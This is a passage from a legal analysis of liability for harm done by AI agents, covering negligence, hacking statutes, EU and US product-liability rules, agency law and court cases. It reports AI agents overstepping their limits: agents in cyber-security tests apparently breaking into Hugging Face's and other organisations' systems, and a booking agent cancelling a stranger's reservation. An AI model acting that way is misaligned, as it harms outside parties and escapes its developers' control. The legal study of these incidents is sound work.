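Most elements of negligence look easier to prove here than in the booking case. OpenAI had asked the models to find ways into computer systems, so it could foresee that they might enter the wrong one. A claimant could argue that OpenAI should have removed the outside link or kept more guardrails on. Removing the link would very probably have prevented the intrusion, and there are detailed records of what the agents did.

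A negligence claim over the Hugging Face breach would be weakest on the question of loss. The company must have spent money investigating and repairing the breach, but American courts disagree about whether interference with data counts as damage to property. If a court treated the cost as purely financial, the claim could fail even with strong evidence of carelessness.

### The attorneys general and the LASST lawsuit

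Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the incident, asserting that the company may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such tests were safe. An attorney general who enforces these statutes doesn't have to prove a private victim's negligence claim.

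On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Constantin notes that CNBC reported this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue AI systems. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit", and in early October it was still at the complaint stage.

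LASST sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, not for negligence. That law lets a private claimant ask a court to stop a business practice that breaks another law, in this case the state's computer-crime statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission, or caused that access, and that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant".

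LASST seeks no damages. Private claimants can't recover them under the Unfair Competition Law, and only the owner or lessee of the affected system can claim them under the computer-crime statute. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna. LASST will still have to prove that it diverted those resources.

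LASST wants an injunction rather than damages. This court order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the order would also cover unlawful and unfair business practices more generally. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes an injunction would lead OpenAI and other companies to change how they develop models.

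An injunction might work better than damages when victims are unlikely to sue, because a company that breaks one can face penalties from the court. But the part on computer access repeats the word "knowingly". If OpenAI's agents broke out again, the company could argue that it had not known what they were doing, and LASST would have to prove otherwise.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. The law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

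AB 316 prevents defendants from arguing that an AI agent's unexpected decision broke the link between their conduct and the harm. The rule applies to OpenAI, to the makers of OpenClaw and to a business that deploys somebody else's agent.

A rule that bars defendants from arguing that the agent acted on its own doesn't make them automatically liable. A claimant still has to prove every element of the claim, and the defendant can still offer evidence about foreseeability, causation and other people's fault. The line between the barred argument and the permitted ones is unclear. A company can't argue that it isn't responsible because the agent acted on its own, but it can apparently argue that no reasonable company could have predicted what the agent would do, even though both arguments rest on the same facts.

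The rule also doesn't relieve the plaintiff of proving the defendant's state of mind. California's computer-crime statute requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, so LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". When OpenAI denies that it knew about the intrusion, it disputes that part of LASST's case rather than offering autonomy as a defence. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports a related allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards.

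### Why hacking laws may reach nobody

A person who did what the agents did would almost certainly face prosecution. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would make them read like a signed confession.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. No OpenAI employee chose to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents chose targets and methods, but they can't be defendants. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cyber-security unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the law as it stands for such a case.

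Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic about a prosecution. One provision covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it could be reckless to run a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. Such a test would be careless, but in the provision they quote, recklessness concerns only the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional.

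Two precedents under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act offer limited guidance on what an agent does without its developer's intent, because both defendants intended the initial act. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a programmer whose self-copying program spread much further than he planned, but he had intended it to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker had intended to send the software update that caused the trouble. Victims can also sue under the Act, but only over a violation, so they too would have difficulty proving intent.

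Repeated incidents might narrow the gap. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do. This argument would be strong in a negligence case but weaker under the hacking law, because knowing that agents sometimes break out differs from knowing that an agent is entering a particular system without permission.

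On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking law. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

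| Route | What someone must prove about the developer | Main obstacle after Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm | The loss may be purely financial |
| Federal hacking law | It intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | No employee chose the target |
| California computer-crime law | It knowingly accessed a computer, or caused the access, without permission | Knowing the general risk may not be enough |
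| Hawley-Murphy bill | It lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Congress has not passed it |

The bill would put a standard very close to negligence into a criminal statute. Almost any advanced coding agent can hack, so the knowledge requirement would exclude few leading developers, and most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, which makes a vague standard more worrying than if only damages were at stake. Fear of prosecution could make developers too cautious.

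Hawley had earlier described a narrower plan, which Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) summarised as liability for "reckless design". Recklessness normally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The choice between "reckless" and "should have known" would probably affect developers more than anything else in the bill.

### The case for negligence

Negligence avoids the intent gap because the claimant only has to show that the developer was careless, not what the agent wanted or understood. This is partly why Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence against scholars who prefer other rules.

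His main argument is that negligence can cover nearly all of the many ways a developer can cause harm. Product liability generally depends on the sale or distribution of a product, so it would be hard to apply to a model that harms outsiders while its developer is still testing it, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. Negligence also covers a developer that lets thieves steal a dangerous model or carelessly gives one to the wrong customer.

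He also argues that courts applying negligence can consider benefits that a developer creates but can't charge for. A stricter rule might lead a company to withhold a model that helps thousands of businesses find flaws in their software.

Ramakrishnan would have courts close the gap for financial and emotional harm by borrowing from criminal law and the law on intentional wrongs. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do what those laws forbid people to do. The stranger in the booking case could then rely on that duty, since a person who used the same flaw to cancel someone's reservation might well have broken a hacking law. The duty would cover Hugging Face only if courts also applied it to agents that a company runs internally.

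His other proposal is to let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction itself when a model has clearly malfunctioned. Claimants could then get to trial without paying experts to reconstruct the developer's decisions. But even careful developers can't prevent every malfunction, so juries that drew the inference too readily would bring the rule close to strict liability.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

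Ramakrishnan's most serious warning is that the threat of tort liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Society relies on them to discover these risks because outsiders know much less about the models. He therefore thinks liability alone is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse".

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent has a flaw that would cause $5m of harm. An investigation costs $0.1m and a repair costs $1m. On average, investigating, and repairing the flaw if it exists, costs $0.3m and avoids $1m of harm, so the developer should do it.

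If the developer doesn't investigate, it pays only when victims can prove that it should have. Investigating is therefore cheaper if the chance that they can prove this is above 30%. Suppose, though, that the flaw, if it exists, has already done $3m of harm that nobody has traced to the agent. Finding and disclosing the flaw would bring claims for that harm too, which raises the average cost of investigating to $0.9m. The developer would then investigate only if the chance of victims proving that it should have was above 90%.

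A developer can be negligent for failing to run an obvious test. But a victim has to persuade a court that a reasonable company would have run the test and would have found the problem. This is hardest to prove for the new and poorly understood risks that most need research.

Companies sometimes look anyway. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own cyber-security tests and found that its models had gained access to the working systems of three organisations. Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three had not detected the intrusion. Through the review, two possible claimants learned of intrusions they might never have discovered. Anthropic may have expected silence to do more harm to its reputation or its dealings with governments, so its decision doesn't show that the legal disincentive is small.

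A duty to report incidents can discourage companies from keeping quiet about them. On 9 October, a White House task force warned that companies must disclose incidents immediately, but Eastland reports that it did not say what would happen if they failed to. A reporting rule also applies only to incidents that a company knows about, so it does little to make companies look for others. Ramakrishnan argues that government bodies or credible independent experts need the power to check that developers are investigating properly.

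### What negligence would lead a developer to build

Developers have most to gain from precautions they can prove in court. Approval prompts, outside audits and lists of blocked actions are good evidence of care, while an extra week that an engineer spends investigating a strange test result leaves little to show a jury. Approval prompts may be becoming a weaker defence, though, because a claimant could cite Anthropic's experiment with paid testers to argue that a prompt alone was not reasonable care.

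Developers also have an incentive to follow custom. A developer whose safeguards match the five-country guidance and its competitors' products can cite both in its defense. One that replaces a familiar prompt with a new automated check has to explain the change if something goes wrong, even if the check stops more harm overall. Hand's tugboat decision weakens this incentive, because a company can be liable for ignoring a cheap, proven device even if its rivals ignore it too.

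A company's records can help either side in a negligence case. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every guardrail decision beforehand, including the risk assessment, the containment measures and the people who approved it. They think a documented analysis could be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. But claimants can usually obtain internal documents, and a memo showing that the company knew of a serious risk and a cheap way to reduce it would help them prove negligence if the company did nothing. Some companies may therefore send risk assessments through their lawyers to keep them confidential, which could prevent engineers who need the assessments from seeing them.

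The agent's own logs raise a similar problem. Full logs help a careful developer show what happened and prevent a repeat, but sparse logs may leave a victim unable to prove causation. Courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they are much less likely to penalise one that never recorded it. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would change the incentive to keep sparse logs. If a jury could infer carelessness from the agent's behaviour alone, the developer would need good records to rebut the inference.

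## When is an agent a defective product?

To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show that the developer was careless, but outsiders often can't find out what the developer did. Strict product liability removes that requirement, though the victim still has to show that the agent was defective. For most agents, proving a defect involves much of the same argument about reasonable care.

### Three kinds of defect

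American courts recognise three kinds of defect:

- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. An agent would have one if a server ran it without the permission check that its developer had written for it.
- A **design defect** is present in every copy, because the design itself is not reasonably safe. A booking agent that could cancel anybody's reservation might have one.
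- A **failure to warn** is the lack of an instruction or warning that would have made the product reasonably safe.

Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. A bottler is liable for a cracked bottle even if no company inspects its bottles more carefully. Strict liability rarely helps the victims of AI agents, because computers copy software almost perfectly, which makes manufacturing defects rare. The KU Leuven law professor Maarten Herbosch explains in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) that most harmful AI outputs come from training rather than from a flaw such as a faulty sensor, so courts usually treat them as design defects.

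### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary person would expect. The alternative-design test, part of risk-utility analysis, requires the victim to describe a different design that the maker could reasonably have used and that would have reduced or avoided the harm. Some American states use one test, some use the other, and some use both.

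In the booking case, the consumer-expectations test favours the stranger, because few people would expect a booking assistant to remove somebody else from a waiting list. But people have had little time to form expectations about agents, and each news report of an agent misbehaving may lower those expectations. California's courts use this test only when people know from everyday use how safe a product should be, and agents may not meet that condition yet.

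Under the alternative-design test, the stranger could propose a confirmation step before every cancellation. In the earlier three-design example, confirming irreversible steps prevented far more harm than it cost, so a court would probably find an agent without such a step defective. But Andrew would probably have approved the cancellation, so the stranger would do better to propose an agent that could not cancel other people's reservations.

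The calculation is the same as in the Hand formula, whether a judge calls the missing confirmation step careless or defective. Neither test requires the developer to confirm almost everything, so the 30 people a year whom the middle design still harms would recover nothing. Under fully strict liability, the developer would pay all of them.

Product liability makes some things easier for victims. The court examines the product, so they don't have to establish who chose the design or why. A shop or importer that sold a defective product may also have to pay, even if it had no part in designing it.

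### Is software a product in American law?

American courts developed strict product liability for things like cars, water heaters and chairs. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as tangible personal property but includes other items if people distribute and use them similarly. Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products, and they disagree about whether social-media platforms are products.

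The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied these rules to AI chatbots in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become dependent on chatbots in the Character A.I. app, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. The defendants argued, among other things, that the app was a service, not a product.

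The court let the product claims go ahead. It treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She could therefore sue over missing age checks, missing reporting tools and chatbots that imitated human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. It cited a Florida case in which the judge had also treated Lyft's app as a product, after a driver allegedly distracted by the app hit someone.

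Design should be easier to separate from content for agents than for chatbots. When an agent deletes a file or cancels a reservation, the harm comes from an action, so the developer would struggle to argue that the claim is about content. Third parties could also sue, at least in Florida, where the state Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976.

*Garcia* is weak authority, however. The court had to assume the mother's allegations were true, and its ruling doesn't bind other courts. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that early wins like this one may offer claimants "false hope". Claims over software inside a physical product avoid the question of whether software is a product, as in the 2025 verdict against Tesla, because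 a car is plainly a product.

### What the EU directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Member states must apply it to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction made the start one day earlier, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Agents on sale before that date may come under the new rules later, because an update that substantially modifies a product makes it a new product.

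A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large may expect, how people will foreseeably use or misuse the product, and how it may change as it learns. This standard is close to the consumer-expectations test, and the victim doesn't have to propose an alternative design.

The manufacturer is liable, and so is a business that puts its name on an agent somebody else built. If the gym had offered its members a booking agent under its own brand, it would count as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component, such as the underlying model, is also liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either company. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from its importer or authorised representative, and a contract cannot take away any of these rights.

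Open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. This might protect the makers of OpenClaw, but it would not protect Anthropic, which sells access to Claude.

Only people can claim, not companies, and only certain losses count:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work
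- destruction or corruption of data that the victim did not use for work

Under the directive, a family whose photos an agent erased could claim the cost of recovering them, but a company whose customer database it wiped would have no claim. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss either, so it wouldn't make the seller of an agent pay if the agent only lost someone money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the customer.

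Victims of financial loss have to use national law, which usually means proving fault. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have presumed causation once they had proved fault and harm, but it was never adopted. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents with agents, including harm during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive the proposal.

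### Evidence that the developer holds

A European victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once a victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The directive also requires courts to presume a defect in three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
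- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. Agents' mistakes are often less obvious. Andrew's agent, for example, did roughly what he had asked.

If the damage is typical of the defect, courts presume causation too. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works internally. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

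These rules reduce the advantage of keeping poor records. A court will presume that a product is defective if the law requires it to log its operation and it can't. Sending risk assessments through in-house lawyers may not keep them secret, because communications with those lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries, Reed Smith warns.

### Updates and undiscovered defects

The maker of a toaster can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defence for software that the manufacturer still controls, which includes software it can update. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers therefore remains responsible for defects that appear later, including those that a safety update would have fixed. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, but a developer that doesn't may have to pay for the resulting harm. Claims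 normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market.

Manufacturers have another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, so a developer gains nothing by skipping a test that other experts know how to run. It might still gain by avoiding research that only it could do, because if outsiders can't examine a model closely, its flaws may remain undiscoverable until the developer looks.

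The defence also depends on how broadly a court defines the defect. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that an agent would exploit one particular gym's booking system, but developers already know that agents sometimes take steps their users didn't authorise. If a court defines the defect in those broader terms, the defence is very weak.

### Which countries are ready?

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries will be late. Around August 2026, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs. Another twelve member states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

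Germany has since implemented the directive. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a post by an Austrian who is about to release his own app. Austria's justice ministry had finished consulting on a draft, but parliament still had no government bill on 4 December. Victims in countries that implement the directive late may have to rely on the old national rules, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

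The new laws will also differ between countries. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that are keeping the defence for undiscoverable defects, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft has no such defence, so a developer could owe damages there for an undiscoverable defect but not in Germany.

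### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create a federal product liability claim for AI. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill tracker, lists it as still in committee. Under the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a developer would be liable if it:

- failed to take reasonable care in designing the system
- failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings
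- broke an express promise about the system
- distributed it in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to foreseeable users or misusers

Only the last claim is strict, and the bill doesn't make clear how strict it is. Victims who allege careless design must usually prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The bill doesn't expressly require this proof for the strict claim, so courts would have to decide what "defective" means there. If they required it, the strict claim would add little to the claim for careless design.

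The bill's definition of harm could matter more, because it includes financial and reputational injury.

| What the agent does | EU directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Injures a passer-by with a delivery robot | Covered | Covered |
| Sends a person's savings to a fraudster | Not covered | Covered as financial injury |
| Wipes a company's customer database | Not covered | Covered as harm, but the company may be unable to sue |
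| Cancels a stranger's place in a class | Not covered | Doubtful without a financial loss |

The company in the third row may be unable to sue because the bill gives that right to individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. An attorney general could still bring the case.

Under the bill, deployers would be liable for harm from their own substantial modifications or intentional misuse. They would also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, courts would have to dismiss a deployer on request if the developer is in the case and able to pay. Victims would then usually have a solvent company to sue, but deployers would have less reason to check an agent's work, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model. The bill would also ban contract terms that waive these rights or unreasonably limit liability.

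### Herbosch's case for adjusting existing law

Both the directive and the bill extend familiar rules to AI. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that this approach is right because agents resemble ordinary products more than most scholars admit. The developer chooses the training data, the model's design and the safeguards, so it can usually prevent harm most cheaply. It can also spread the cost through its prices.

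Negligence law would apply to users who understand the risks. Herbosch gives the example of a doctor who treats a patient based solely on GPT-5's analysis of the symptoms. Making OpenAI pay for any resulting harm could discourage it from releasing an imperfect but useful tool. He argues that users should bear less responsibility when a system is too complex for them to judge.

One of Herbosch's adjustments would let courts award victims the full harm multiplied by the probability that the defect caused it, as they can when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery. Suppose a safeguard costs $0.1m a year and would prevent 40 of 100 harms, each worth $20,000. The chance that it would have prevented any particular harm is 40%, so under the usual rule no victim can prove causation and the developer saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Under Herbosch's rule, each victim would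 receive $8,000. The developer would owe $0.8m, equal to the harm that the safeguard would have prevented, and would have good reason to install it.

This is a strong proposal because it corrects the incentive without making developers pay for harm they couldn't have avoided. But it requires an estimate of how well the safeguard works, so it would depend on developers disclosing their data.

Herbosch also suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. This is less convincing, because a court can find a cracked bottle defective by comparing it with the bottle the maker intended, but a developer usually trains its model on the data it intended to use. To call that data inadequate, the court would need a standard for adequate data, and it would probably end up asking what a reasonable developer would have used.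 The idea works better when the data differs from what the developer intended to use, for example because an attacker tampered with it.

### Behaviour that nobody designed

A more basic objection is that defect tests suit products whose makers decided how they should behave. OpenAI didn't design its agents to break into Hugging Face, and their conduct wasn't a departure from a blueprint, as a cracked bottle is. The company could hardly have warned Hugging Face about a particular attack it didn't foresee.

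The AI LEAD Act includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" in its definition of a system's design. An explanatory, non-binding recital in the EU directive would keep a manufacturer liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Both would prevent developers from using surprise as an excuse, but neither specifies how often an agent must cause unexpected harm before it counts as defective.

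Suppose an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks. A court could treat every such action as proof of a defect, but that would come close to making the developer liable whether or not the agent is defective. It could instead compare the failure rate with what a better design could achieve, which is much like a negligence test. The victim would also struggle to name that better design, because "a better-trained model" is too vague and retraining a model to remove one behaviour can introduce others.

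Product liability therefore works best for harm caused by missing safeguards around a model, such as permission limits, and worst for harm caused by the model's own judgement. Herbosch accepts that the law may eventually have to focus more on the agent's own behaviour.

Both texts mainly cover systems that a company has sold, distributed or put into commercial use. They therefore do little about agents that escape from a developer's own tests, the gap that Ramakrishnan identified in product liability.

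### Which designs product liability rewards

The alternative-design test encourages developers to adopt safeguards that already exist. Once one company sells an agent with an automated check on dangerous commands, people harmed by a rival's agent can cite that check as a reasonable alternative. Their evidence is even better if the rival's own agent has a safer mode that is off by default. The test does less to encourage developers to invent new safeguards, because a new safeguard can become evidence against products they have already sold. The directive reduces this problem by not treating a product as defective just because a better one exists.

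The European rules also encourage developers to monitor their agents and repair them after release. But a developer's responsibility for later defects depends on its control over the product, so it could reduce that responsibility by giving up the ability to update the product. For example, a developer might lower its legal risk by letting customers download a model and then ending support, even if a known flaw remained. Under the AI LEAD Act, a design is judged as it was at the time of sale or distribution, so developers would have less reason to repair an agent after release.

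Warnings are the cheapest response, and in American law they can protect the company even when nobody reads them. The Florida court in *Garcia* noted that a person who didn't read a product's warning label can't win a claim for failure to warn, because a better label would have made no difference. A developer could therefore add a long list of dangers to its terms of service and be safer in court even if it expects most users to skip the list, though this is defensive design unless the warning changes what users do.

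Under the EU directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a European developer has more reason to remove the danger. The rule matters most for third parties. Even if Andrew had read a warning that his agent might interfere with other people's bookings, the stranger on the waiting list would not have seen it.

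## Can the law treat an agent like an employee?

Product liability is least useful for harm that comes from a model's own judgement, because the victim has to name a better design. Employers' liability avoids this problem. If a hotel porter carelessly drops a suitcase on a guest's foot, the hotel owes damages even if it chose and trained the porter well, so the guest doesn't have to show what the hotel should have done differently.

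### How agency law works

Agency law governs people and companies that act for others, known as agents or legal agents. Software is not an agent in this sense. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the standard American definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, under which an agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person consents. What the parties call their relationship doesn't determine whether it is an agency relationship.

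Authority determines which contracts bind the principal. Actual authority covers what a legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did. Suppose Andrew, the user in the booking case, has a human assistant. He tells the gym that she handles all his bookings, but privately tells her to spend no more than $50. If she buys a $200 pass, she lacks actual authority, but Andrew still owes the gym $200 because it had no way of knowing about the limit.

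Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm caused by wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment, which roughly means while doing the employer's work. The victim has to prove that the employee did something wrong, usually by being careless, but not that the employer did.

The rule generally doesn't cover independent contractors, such as a plumber who comes to fix a tap. An employee, by contrast, works for someone who directs how they do the job, or who is entitled to, according to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026). A worker can therefore be an employee even if the employer never gives such directions.

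Breaking the employer's rules doesn't necessarily take an employee outside the scope of employment. A delivery driver who speeds against company policy is still making deliveries. Courts distinguish a detour, a small departure from the job, from a frolic, in which the employee goes off on business of their own. A driver who stops for coffee has probably made a detour. One who takes the van to the beach for the weekend is on a frolic, and the employer isn't vicariously liable for an accident on the way.

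If a human assistant had removed the stranger from the waiting list to please Andrew, she would have been acting in the course of her work for him, so Andrew would probably be liable for any wrong she committed. But treating the agent like an employee would not make a lost place in a gym class a harm that tort law compensates.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that an AI system is property under current law. It has no rights and owes no duties. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes under which AI "shall not be granted personhood". The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so a program can't give the consent that agency requires.

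The bigger obstacle to vicarious liability is that AI agents have no legal duties. An employer is liable because its employee did wrong, and an agent that owes no duty of care can't breach one. A court could instead ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been negligent. That test might work for a cancelled reservation, but it is harder to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion because no person works at that speed.

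Courts have nevertheless made businesses answer for their AI systems, mostly by treating the system as part of the business.

### The airline chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket. It also linked to a page where the airline said it didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

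In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are regularly held liable for what their staff tell customers.

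The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, not agency law. A company must take reasonable care to give its customers accurate information, and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal found Air Canada careless without evidence of how the airline built or tested the chatbot, which in practice comes close to holding the company liable for the error itself.

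Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt had no lawyer. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal, so a better-prepared company might win on similar facts.

The airline's duty arose because Moffatt was a customer who relied on what it said. If the gym had offered its members a booking agent, a member who lost money because of the agent's false statements could use the same reasoning. The case would not help the stranger on the waiting list, who had no dealings with Andrew and didn't rely on any statement.

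### The hiring software

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and every one rejected him. Once, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination. The federal statutes he relied on cover employers and "any agent" of an employer.

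The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let part of Mobley's case against Workday go ahead. If Mobley's allegations were true, employers had delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday, whose software took part in the decisions instead of simply applying the employers' criteria. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating a job to software from delegating it to a person.

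She also described a gap that agency liability would fill. Suppose a vendor secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it don't know, so they aren't liable for intentional discrimination. Unless the vendor is liable as their agent, apparently nobody is.

The legal agent in this reasoning is Workday, not its software, so the ruling doesn't make an AI system anyone's employee. Employers can't inspect how Workday scores applicants, so it's doubtful that they control Workday. Chang responds that they keep enough control because they can reconfigure features, audit results, override a rejection or end the contract. This is a reasonable argument for calling Workday a legal agent. But some courts require much more control before they treat a legal agent as an employee, a status that would make the principal vicariously liable.

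The ruling depends on the words "any agent" in anti-discrimination statutes, which general tort law lacks. Lin also ruled before considering any evidence, and she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Workday still has a lot at stake because in May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide, and the company has disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In March 2026, Workday asked for permission to appeal early.

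In the booking case, this reasoning might make Andrew the principal and Anthropic, or the makers of OpenClaw, his legal agent. Andrew had no right to tell either company how to do its work, so neither looks like his employee. He would therefore not be vicariously liable for their wrongs. The stranger would have to prove that one of the companies had itself committed a tort.

### Google's AI summaries

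The Munich Regional Court (2026) attributed an AI system's output directly to the company that built it. Its judgment of 28 May concerned the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. When someone searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", the summary began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious business practices. Google's system had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and none of the linked pages made that connection.

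German law protects search engines from most liability for other people's pages until someone reports an obvious violation. The court held that this protection didn't apply because the AI had evaluated sources and combined them into new statements of Google's own. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court added that the publisher couldn't sue the linked websites over an accusation they had never made.

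Google argued that users could check the statements by following the links. The court replied that the chance to disprove a false statement doesn't normally excuse the person who makes it. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google repeated the argument in its response to the ruling.

The ruling is an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It awards no damages. German courts can grant such an injunction without finding fault, but they usually have to find fault to award damages. The judges left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains, because the publisher had already complained. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* lists related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm case can go to Germany's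 Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the question.

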